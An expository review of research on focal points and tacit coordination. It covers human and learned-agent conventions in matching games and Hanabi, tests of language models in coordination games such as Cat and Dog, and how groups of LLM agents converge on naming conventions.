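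In *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000), Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster modelled the search for focal points in two ways, with decision theory and with step-logic, which tracks what an agent has concluded after each step of reasoning. Their algorithm led two robots to choose the same object in a very high percentage of simulations. In *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (2010), Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein call this unsurprising, because both robots ran the same algorithm. A person looking at the same objects might well choose a different one.

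### Predicting people's choices

Zuckerman and colleagues trained programs to predict which option a person would choose when trying to match another person's choice. They replaced the two uniqueness properties with *singularity*, which covers anything that sets an option apart. They also added *firstness*, the property of coming first in a list or being nearest to the player.

A designer still has to decide what each property means in a particular game. Zuckerman and colleagues give the example of two players who must pick the same number from 15, 18, 100, 8 and 13. The number 100 is in the middle of the list, is the largest, and is the only one with three digits, so it gets three points. No other number gets more than two. But if the designer ignores the number of digits and counts only odd numbers and primes as singular, 100, 15 and 13 tie with two points each.

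The researchers collected people's choices in three games. In one, players saw a five-by-five board with three identical piles of money and picked the pile they thought most other people would pick. The squares were white, yellow or red, and one square was the players' starting position. More than 275 people played about 3,000 randomly generated boards online. In another game, 82 students each chose one of five election candidates from a list giving their sex, age, height and profession. In the third, 78 students each chose one of seven shapes in a row.

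The researchers measured each pile's singularity by how rare its square's colour was, and its firstness by the number of steps from the starting position. A pile had centrality if it lay directly between the other two. On one board, the nearest pile was two steps away on a common white square, and another was three steps away on a rarer yellow square. The yellow pile had the higher average score, 0.75 compared with 0.69.

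Zuckerman and colleagues compared three programs. One learned from a raw description of each board or list. Another learned only from each option's scores on the four properties, so it could work out how much weight people gave each property. The third chose the option with the highest average score, without any learning. The program that learned from raw descriptions did only slightly better than guessing. The table shows how much the properties raised its accuracy.

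| Game | Accuracy of random guessing | Gain from learning with the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Piles of money | 33% | 28 percentage points |
| Candidates | 20% | 22 percentage points |
| Shapes | 14% | 18 percentage points |

The properties also helped when the boards changed. The researchers replaced the three colours with four black-and-white textures, changed the grid to six by four, and collected choices from 85 more students. The program trained on raw descriptions of the old boards did no better than guessing. The untrained program was right about 45 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the properties was right about 62 per cent of the time, only around five percentage points lower than on the original boards.

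Accuracy depended on how far one option stood out. When the best pile's average score was more than 0.35 above the next best, the trained program predicted 78 per cent of choices. When the scores were close, picking the highest was no better than guessing. The trained program was also less accurate in a harder version where players could meet at any of eight squares, with pictures of trees, grass, stones or lakes. It predicted 34 per cent of choices, compared with 16 per cent for the program trained on raw descriptions.

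In all these tests, the programs predicted choices that people had made when paired with human partners. People who know their partner is a machine might choose differently.

### Knowledge the properties leave out

The same four properties can point to different options for different groups. Schelling asked people to choose the same square on a four-by-four grid, and 24 of 41 chose the upper-left corner. When Zuckerman and colleagues asked 81 students in Israel the same question, 40 chose the upper-left corner and 32 the upper-right. The researchers suggest this is because the students write from right to left. A program that always chose the upper-left corner would match 59 per cent of Schelling's respondents but only 49 per cent of these students.

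Being listed first may explain part of the preference for heads over tails. When the question was "Heads or Tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads. When it was "Tails or Heads?", only 13 of 29 did. But order does not explain the whole preference, since 45 per cent of people chose heads when it was listed second and only 23 per cent chose tails when it was.

Other cues came from knowledge that no general rule would contain. In one version of the election game, the researchers named the candidates Brown, Cohen, Jones, Mitchell and White. The share of students choosing the second candidate rose from 16 to 27 per cent when that candidate was called Cohen, a common name in Israel. Adding a fixed bonus for the name improved the program's accuracy by 9 per cent, but the researchers had to know about the name to add it.

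In a small trial of the game with piles of money, 14 graduate students tended to choose piles in the same row or column as the starting position, even when another pile was fewer steps away. Some of them worked in robotics, where it helps to limit how often a robot turns, and they knew that their partners came from the same class. A program would need information about the players as well as the board to predict these choices.

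### Matching like with like

Often one partner knows something that the other does not and has to point to it. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who wants strawberries but shares no language with the shopkeeper. The customer waves a red hat, and the shopkeeper understands because strawberries are also red. Ma and colleagues investigated whether agents could learn to use such resemblances without human data. They published a later version as *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2023).

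In one card game, a hinter and a guesser each hold five cards that both can see. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one card from their own hand, the guesser chooses one from theirs, and both win a point if the guesser's choice has the same number and letter as the target.

A hinter whose target is 2B can show a 2B if they have one. Otherwise, a card with the same number or letter is a natural choice. Sometimes the players must consider what the hinter could have shown instead. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the target were 1B, the hinter would have shown their own 1B. A hint of 3C therefore suggests 2A, even though the two cards share neither a number nor a letter.

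In a standard neural network, the cards are inputs and each possible play is a separate output. Nothing connects the output for playing a 2B with the input that represents a 2B. The network can therefore learn to treat 2B as a signal for 3C as easily as for 2B, and separate training runs produce different codes.

Ma and colleagues tried a network that takes the features of a possible action as an input too, and combines them with the features of the visible cards through attention. To see why this helps, write each card as six numbers, with a 1 for its number, a 1 for its letter and 0 elsewhere. The card 2B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying two cards position by position and adding the results counts the features they share:

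2B · 2B = 2,  2B · 2C = 1,  2B · 3C = 0.

Attention calculates products of this kind after multiplying each card by learned weights. In the simplest case, the weights leave the cards unchanged, and an action gets a higher value the more it resembles the target. A small change to the weights affects every pair of cards, so a rule about resemblance is easier to learn than a separate meaning for each card. But the weights can just as easily reverse the sign, giving higher values to actions that resemble the target less.

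Both rules appeared in training. The researchers trained 20 pairs of agents with each method and shuffled the cards so that the agents could not use card positions. An agent choosing at random would score 0.28.

| Method | Score with own partner | Score across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Network that reads the cards one at a time | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Attention to the cards only | 0.87 | 0.27 |
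| Attention to cards and actions, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Attention to cards and actions, runs that match like with like | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Attention to cards and actions, runs that match unlike cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Other-play with a standard network | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief learning with a standard network, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Applying attention only to the cards did not help, because the actions were still separate outputs. Off-belief learning performed at chance even with familiar partners. Its training discourages agents from giving meaning to messages that carry no penalty, such as the hints in this game.

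Joint attention to cards and actions reduced the many possible codes to two, but training did not favour either. Agents from different groups scored close to zero when paired. If the groups were equally common, the average across runs would be about (0.77 + 0.71)/4 = 0.37, as in the table. The split can make joint attention perform worse than a standard network. In an easier game where both players held the same three cards, the standard network scored 0.87 across runs and joint attention scored 0.45.

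The way designers represent the cards also affects how well agents coordinate across runs. In a version with numbers from 0 to 19 and no letters, agents with joint attention scored 0.36 across runs when the program represented each number as an unrelated symbol. When it used an encoding that reflected how close the numbers were, the runs again formed two groups, and agents within each group scored above 0.9 together. One group sorted both hands in the same order, so that hints of 1, 2 and 3 stood for 2, 3 and 4. The other group sorted one hand in reverse.

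Ma and colleagues asked ten university students to give hints in 15 games each. Other students from the group then guessed the targets, as did agents from the runs that matched like with like. Nobody received feedback, and the hinters were told to assume that their partner was human. The students guessed correctly in 75 per cent of games and the agents in 77 per cent. With only 150 games, the difference could easily be due to chance. The agents chose the same card as the human guesser in 81 per cent of games, compared with 41 per cent for agents with a standard network.

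These agents had never trained on human data, so much of what they needed came from the architecture. But the researchers chose the group of agents that resembled people. When agents in the other group had a card identical to the target, they never showed it. A developer who trained one agent and released it without checking would have roughly an even chance of getting the wrong kind. The developer could tell which kind it was by watching a few games, so people would still need to supply some information here, but very little.

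### Human and machine conventions in Hanabi

The students and agents could succeed with a single hint because one 2B resembles another. In the card game Hanabi, experienced players also rely on conventions they have learned from others. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal compare these conventions with those of agents at five levels of off-belief learning, where agents at each level interpret hints based on the level before.

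The team loses a life when someone plays a card that does not fit any of the piles. For every card played, the researchers calculated the probability of this failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate from the average of these probabilities to get the "convention gap". Suppose five plays have failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and one of them fails. The predicted rate is 40 per cent and the actual rate is 20 per cent, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A large gap suggests that players learned more from the hints than their literal content.

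The gap rose from 1.6 points for level-1 agents to 21.7 for level-5 agents. It was 26.2 points in 425 games from a website where people play Hanabi. The people therefore relied more on conventions than the level-5 agents did, even though they averaged only 18.5 out of 25 and the agents averaged 24.2.

| What the partner has just done | Share of level-5 plays | Share of human plays | Level-5 gap | Human gap |
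|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted the card's colour | 40.4% | 29.0% | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Hinted the card's rank | 24.3% | 24.5% | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Hinted the colour of a different card | 0.28% | 2.64% | 13.7 | 61.3 |
| Hinted the rank of a different card | 0.19% | 1.33% | 10.3 | 41.1 |

People and agents share the convention that a colour hint means "play this card". The hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, so going by its literal meaning alone, the cards that level-5 agents played straight after one had a 41 per cent chance of failing, but they failed less than 1 per cent of the time. This convention accounts for three-quarters of the total gap at level 5. On shared conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so most of the agreement had appeared after two rounds of training.

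They differed most when a hint pointed to a card other than the one it touched. In 193 cases, people responded to a colour hint about one card by immediately playing another card that no hint had ever touched. The literal chance of failure was about 70 per cent, but only 6 per cent of these plays failed. Fukushima and Puphal connect these plays with a convention called the finesse, which the website's players teach one another.

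For example, suppose every pile has reached 1 and Ann tells Bob that one of his cards is a 3, which he can't play yet. If Bob assumes that Ann wants him to play something, he may infer that he also holds the 2 that must come first. He uses the convention to work out which position in his hand to play it from.

Off-belief learning may explain why the agents lack this convention. If the policy at one level does not use a hint about one card to indicate another, the policy at the next level is unlikely to learn to interpret hints that way. Matching like with like would not be enough, because the hinted card and the card to play may share no feature. Firstness might draw Bob's attention to the newest card, but Bob would still need to know that the hint was meant to indicate a card other than the hinted one.

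Players do not need to develop the convention with each partner. Pairs who appeared together only once in the data, and whose members had each played at most two of the recorded games, still had a gap of 22 points. They share knowledge of a published system, much as Schelling's respondents shared knowledge of a railway station. The pattern of gaps was very similar in a second collection of games from the same community. The results do not describe people who have never learned the system.

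Pairings of agents from different levels show how a convention can mislead. After a colour hint, level-5 agents failed less than 1 per cent of the time when paired with each other, but 13 per cent of the time with a level-1 partner, which did not use colour hints to mean "play". These mixed pairs scored 19.3 on average, below the 21.1 for pairs of level-1 agents. Fukushima and Puphal, who ran these tests, did not pair agents with people.

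An agent trained to imitate people can learn some of their conventions and miss others. Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 human games and tested it with a level-5 partner. It learned to play cards after a colour hint, with a gap of 60 points when the hint was about its newest card. But when the colour hint was about a different card, its gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. It had learned to play unhinted cards without learning when this was safe. When it played its newest card without a hint about it, it failed 95.5 per cent of the time.

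The agent trained to imitate people lost conventions that seldom appeared in its training data. An agent trained the same way on level-5 games largely kept the original's pattern of conventions, so the method was not generally at fault. Researchers often test agents with imitators instead of people, and Fukushima and Puphal warn that an imitator can resemble people overall but miss the conventions that distinguish people from machines.

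More training data may help. When the researchers trained imitators of level-5 agents on 20,000 games instead of about 1,900, the correlation with the original's pattern of gaps rose from 0.84 to 0.97. Language models train on far more human data than this. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' focal points with those of people.

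## Tests on language models

Language models can read a game's labels and rules, and two studies from 2026 tested how far this helps them make matching choices without communicating. Aharon and colleagues found that models often coordinated at least as well as people. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found that leading models often failed to coordinate in games with only a handful of possible moves.

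### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the models the 28 lists of options that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people, 14 from each city. The instructions were again to pick an option, to guess a partner's choice, or to coordinate with a partner. The prompt described the partner as another language model. The researchers asked each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. They tested more than 20 models but based their main comparison on seven with downloadable weights: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss.

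The score is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 on a list of any length. On a list of five, perfect agreement scores 5, and a score of 2.5 means two randomly chosen answers match half the time.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
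| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each model column combines answers from a single family. When the researchers pooled all seven models, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham. Models from one family give less varied answers, so they match one another more often. The family scores are therefore closer to self-play scores, while the pooled scores are closer to cross-play scores.

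The models' advantage over people was largest when the task did not call for matching answers. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had to coordinate instead of just picking. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities. Most of the models' agreement seems to come from similar default choices rather than from coordination.

Some of these habits differ from people's. One Nottingham list was Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were coordinating mostly chose money and scored 4.33, but the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. On a list of years, the models frequently chose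 1979 because it was the only prime number.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the options by uniqueness, its complement, centrality and extremeness. In Nottingham, people's choices covered most of these properties, but the larger GPT-oss model favoured central options. The researchers think this bias helps explain the models' weaker results there. The classification is less reliable than the choices themselves because it depends on what one model labelled "central" in a list of prizes or days.

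Raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high did not improve its score and sometimes lowered it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help it coordinate when its partner sees the options in a different order.

### Telling a model where its partner lives

The researchers also added advice to the prompt. Neither recommending the option most unlike the others nor explaining the four properties had much effect overall. Telling the model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city did help. With this prompt, Llama's coordination score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for Nottingham and from 2.24 to 2.59 for Amsterdam. Qwen's rose from 2.14 to 2.31 for Nottingham and from 1.92 to 2.80 for Amsterdam. On the list of days and times, the models now chose Saturday night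 in nearly every case and scored 4.74.

These scores measure how well models agree with one another, and models can agree on an option that people would not choose. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to coordinate favoured Florida and scored 2.88. Models advised to pick the most distinctive option favoured Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. Despite the similar scores, a model that chose Ontario would fail to match a person who chose Florida.

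Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing answers from people with answers from the larger GPT-oss model. In Nottingham, the mixed group's coordination score was 0.87 lower than that of people alone, and the prompt about culture reduced this gap to 0.49. In Amsterdam, the prompt reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.09. The prompt therefore brought the model's choices closer to people's, but people still coordinated slightly better without the model.

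Reasoning could also lead a model to rely on facts that were too obscure. With high reasoning effort, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, and red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour.

### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues also tested a mixed-motive game called the Bargaining Table. Two players, Blue and Orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and discs of different values lie on other squares. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to Blue or Orange. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value.

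In one game, two discs worth 3 each lie nearer to Blue, and three discs worth 3, 1 and 2 lie nearer to Orange. If both players assign each disc to whoever is nearer, they get 6 each. If Blue claims everything while Orange follows the rule, Blue gets 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 and Orange loses 1.2. If both claim everything, they lose 2.4 each. Distance gives the players a way to divide the discs without a dispute, even though it does not affect what a disc is worth.

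The researchers tested different strategies as Blue against the recorded choices of students who had played Orange. The table gives total payoffs across all ten games.

| Blue's strategy | Blue | Orange | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Assign each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

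GPT-oss played much like the distance-based strategy, and both sides did better than when people played Blue. The model would have earned more by claiming every disc, because the students had conceded so many. But the students were not responding to the model, and people might concede less after a few games against a player who claimed everything.

Using a larger model mainly raised the partner's payoff. With the basic prompt, the smaller and larger versions of GPT-oss earned almost the same amount, 28.5 on average, but their partner, Orange, earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. Increasing the reasoning setting did not reliably improve either player's payoff.

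### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues tested text agents, which choose one move at a time, and code agents, which write a program that can play either role. In the prompts, the researchers explained how they would pair agents and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score.

Their main example is Cat and Dog, the game with Alice, Bob and the light bulb that Hu and colleagues had used to test off-belief learning. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also remove the wall for a safe total of 5 or end the game for 1. In this version, Bob can decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

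If Bob shares Alice's code with probability *p* and always guesses, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which is better than the safe 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so Alice should remove the wall when she plays with a stranger.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then turned the light on for a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "natural" because a light is an active warning, and guessed dog.

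The researchers also asked text agents for a move 100 times from the same position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think instead removed the wall as Alice and, as Bob, declined to guess if they saw only the light.

The effect of reasoning effort varied between models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often assumed a shared code that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74 per cent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11 per cent of the time at high effort.

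Code agents had similar trouble. The table gives the average score of each model's programs with three kinds of partner.

| Model | The same program | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

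Each model wrote only six programs, so the middle column is based on three pairings per model. Even so, Gemini's perfect score with its own programs clearly did not carry over to programs by other models. The other-play agents in Hanabi had the same weakness.

### Changing the words and leaving the payoffs alone

Hayler and colleagues next changed the wording of Cat and Dog, which should not affect a player who reasons only from the payoffs. When they replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game early more often, and did so even more often when they translated the description into German. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini played badly in every version.

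Translation is a particular problem for the many programs that relied on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Even in English, the programs did not all order the signals the same way. Some put "on" first and used it for the cat, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and used "off" for the cat.

When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It turned the light on for both animals instead, so its copy could only guess. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, told the same thing, removed the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95 per cent. The information should have made the game easier, because a model that always finds the same code natural could use it with a copy of itself and score 10.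 The models behaved as if they shared a code with their copies, but they did not use one consistently.

### The alphabet and the red arrow

Labels can also help models earn more than the safe payoff. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before responding. Choosing B lets the pair secure 8 points. They can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal which card they hold, but A could stand for 1 and C for 2, or the reverse.

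Nearly all the code agents matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 points when paired. Traditional methods for zero-shot coordination cannot use alphabetical order and would score 8. The text agents were less consistent. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88 and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast 7.80, because about one game in five ended with no points.

In the original Tiny Hanabi, the same alphabetical convention rules out a guaranteed 10, which the payoffs allow only if A stands for 2 and C for 1. Some programs used this mapping and others followed the alphabet, so programs written by different models averaged only 6.48 when paired.

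Language models did much better in the hint game that Ma and colleagues had used with people and neural networks. Hayler and colleagues tested four models as hinters. All of them gave the hint a person would give when they held the target card, when they had to show a similar card, and when they had to rely on the guesser to rule out a card. When the hint required both similarity and ruling out, they gave the human hint 94 per cent of the time. Unlike some of the neural networks, the language models already favoured similarity.

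The models still failed occasionally because they looked for a cleverer rule than matching cards by likeness. In one game the target was 1B and the hinter showed a 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had devised a code in which that hint stood for a different card. Code agents did this routinely, sorting the cards and matching them by position instead of by likeness, and they scored poorly with one another.

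Knowledge of human conventions can mislead models too. Experienced Hanabi players often assume that a partner hints only at cards that will be useful later. In a smaller version of the game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that identified two cards as 1s, although the older card duplicated one already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed that both were playable and played the older one. The team lost its only life, and its score fell to zero.

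In the Semantic Selection game, players must choose the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a big red arrow points to a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote six programs that all chose the lever with the arrow, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. The other models alternated between the two. If half of the programs choose each lever, two programs match only half the time and average about 0.5, although either lever would be nearly optimal if everyone chose it. People had the same difficulty in the pie game when they could choose a red slice or a white slice that paid more.

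### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents the same short set of principles, called a coordination-friendly definition. It is a kind of posted rule that describes how to choose an action instead of naming one. The version they wrote by hand tells the agent to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent must check whether another equivalent signalling code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles.

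In Cat and Dog, this rules out the light bulb and leaves the wall. The researchers paired four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one another, and every pairing scored 5 in all five of its games. Giving the models examples of good play from three other games was much less reliable.

Results were more mixed elsewhere. The table compares pairs of copies playing as text agents, with and without the principles. The last two columns give the share of games that ended in a serious failure.

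| Game | Model | Score without | Score with | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |

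The ten-round game works like Cat and Dog, except that players can learn from earlier rounds. If they begin with opposite codes but then agree on one, they lose 10 points in the first round and earn 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 80. With the principles, the agents paid to reveal the answer every time and earned 5 points a round, or 50 in total. They never established a code because any code would have been arbitrary at first.

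In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. One has to go first, but nothing distinguishes them. With the principles, Grok's average score improved because the bridge collapsed less often, and each collapse loses 1,000 points. But failures became more common because each player waited for the other, and taking too long also counts as a failure.

The principles reduced the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Code agents benefited less. The principles raised their average score with programs by other models from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog and led them to choose the 1.01 lever consistently in the Semantic Selection game. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, however, the average fell from 9.53 to 7.10 as some programs stopped using an alphabetical code that had worked.

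The researchers also had a language model revise the principles repeatedly, keeping versions that improved scores between programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. This produced one sentence telling agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations by a partner. Grok 4.1 Fast did better as a text agent with this sentence than with the handwritten principles, and other models' programs gained modestly when they played one another. Neither the sentence nor the handwritten principles raised scores in the small version of Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues prefer excessive caution to relying on codes that may fail badly, but they leave open how to avoid both.

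### Two tasks that call for different judgements

The two studies give models tasks with different requirements. When two players choose from a list of cities, they have no safe alternative, and a player who chooses wrongly only misses the prize. Any tendency the players share improves their score, even if neither knows that they share it. In Cat and Dog, a player also has to judge whether the partner is likely to use the same code. A player who wrongly assumes that the partner will use it gets −10 instead of 5.

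A score that looks good in one study can also be far too low for the other. Llama scored 2.50 in Nottingham, better than people's 2.18, but on a list of five that means matching only half the time. If Alice and Bob shared a code half the time, signalling would average 0. To beat the safe option, they would need to share it more than 75 per cent of the time, equivalent to a score above 3.75 on a list of five.

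The prompts that helped in each study were nearly opposite. The prompt about culture encouraged models to use what they knew about their partner's background, while the written principles told them to avoid conventions that could easily have been different. Hayler and colleagues also used a game more like the one with lists of cities, in which players had to meet at one of several equally good cells in an 11-by-11 grid. Giving models the principles lowered the average score between programs written by different models from 0.93 to 0.73. But two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, playing as text agents, improved from 0.62 to 0.97, so the principles do not always prevent agents from finding a prominent option.

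Models can interpret a partner's action when the payoffs allow only one meaning. In another of the games, Alice can see whether Bob's lever will release a tiger or a trampoline, and Bob can see whether she jumps before he decides whether to pull it. She has a reason to jump only if it is a trampoline, so Bob should pull if she jumps. Several models wrote programs that use this solution, which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms usually miss. In Cat and Dog, the payoffs are consistent with either meaning of the light. Hayler and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot distinguish poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that the players share no code, but the trampoline result suggests that this failure is an important part of the problem.

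### Conventions in groups of models

Models that start without a convention can establish one if they meet repeatedly. Researchers often study this with the naming game, in which two agents from a group each choose a word and gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in 2025 that groups of language models playing this game could converge on one word when any agent could meet any other.

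In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each had three neighbours. The agents chose from ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose the letters about equally often, so no letter was an obvious focal point. They varied the network and let agents remember their last two, five or ten meetings, across a total of 432 runs.

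Short paths connected all the agents in the decentralised networks, while the centralised ones had tighter clusters or longer paths. The settling time in the table is the number of meetings before the variety of letters in use stopped changing much.

| Network | Meetings remembered | Final matching rate | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
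| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

In decentralised networks, agents with a longer memory took longer to settle on a letter because they retained outdated information about what others were choosing. In centralised networks, a longer memory helped agents settle faster because those in a cluster kept receiving the same information from their neighbours. But these networks often settled on several letters at once, so an agent could match most of its neighbours while a nearby cluster used another letter. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than others, and a longer memory made this worse.

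A rule based on partners' recent choices fitted the agents' choices better than a rule based on the agents' own past rewards. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the full experiment with only one model, Gemini, and did not let it reason before answering. When they showed 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini about 94 per cent.

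The randomness of a model's answers also affects how quickly agents agree. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness. Higher temperatures slowed agreement among agents running a Llama model but sped it up among agents running Microsoft's Phi-3.

A group's convention may depend on the model as well as on chance. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups can develop a bias towards one word even when individual agents have none. This could happen if a model with no initial preference switches more readily to one word than to the other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that, above a certain group size, every simulated group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That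 size ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The paper argues that such a regularity is no longer a norm, because repeated runs never produce an alternative. It could still be a convention in Lewis's sense, since the other word would work just as well if everyone used it.

Critics have objected that these results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which models only reproduce what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the objection overlooks group dynamics, including biases that single agents lack and the ability of a small minority to overturn a convention.

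Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied both effects in simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using response probabilities from four models. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs whatever the network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". "She" won 95 per cent of runs in groups of 1,000 where any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 71 per cent when each agent had only four neighbours.

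The researchers then added agents that always used the losing word. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of these agents needed to convert everyone else was 16 per cent when they were placed at random, 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections, and 3 per cent when they had the most.
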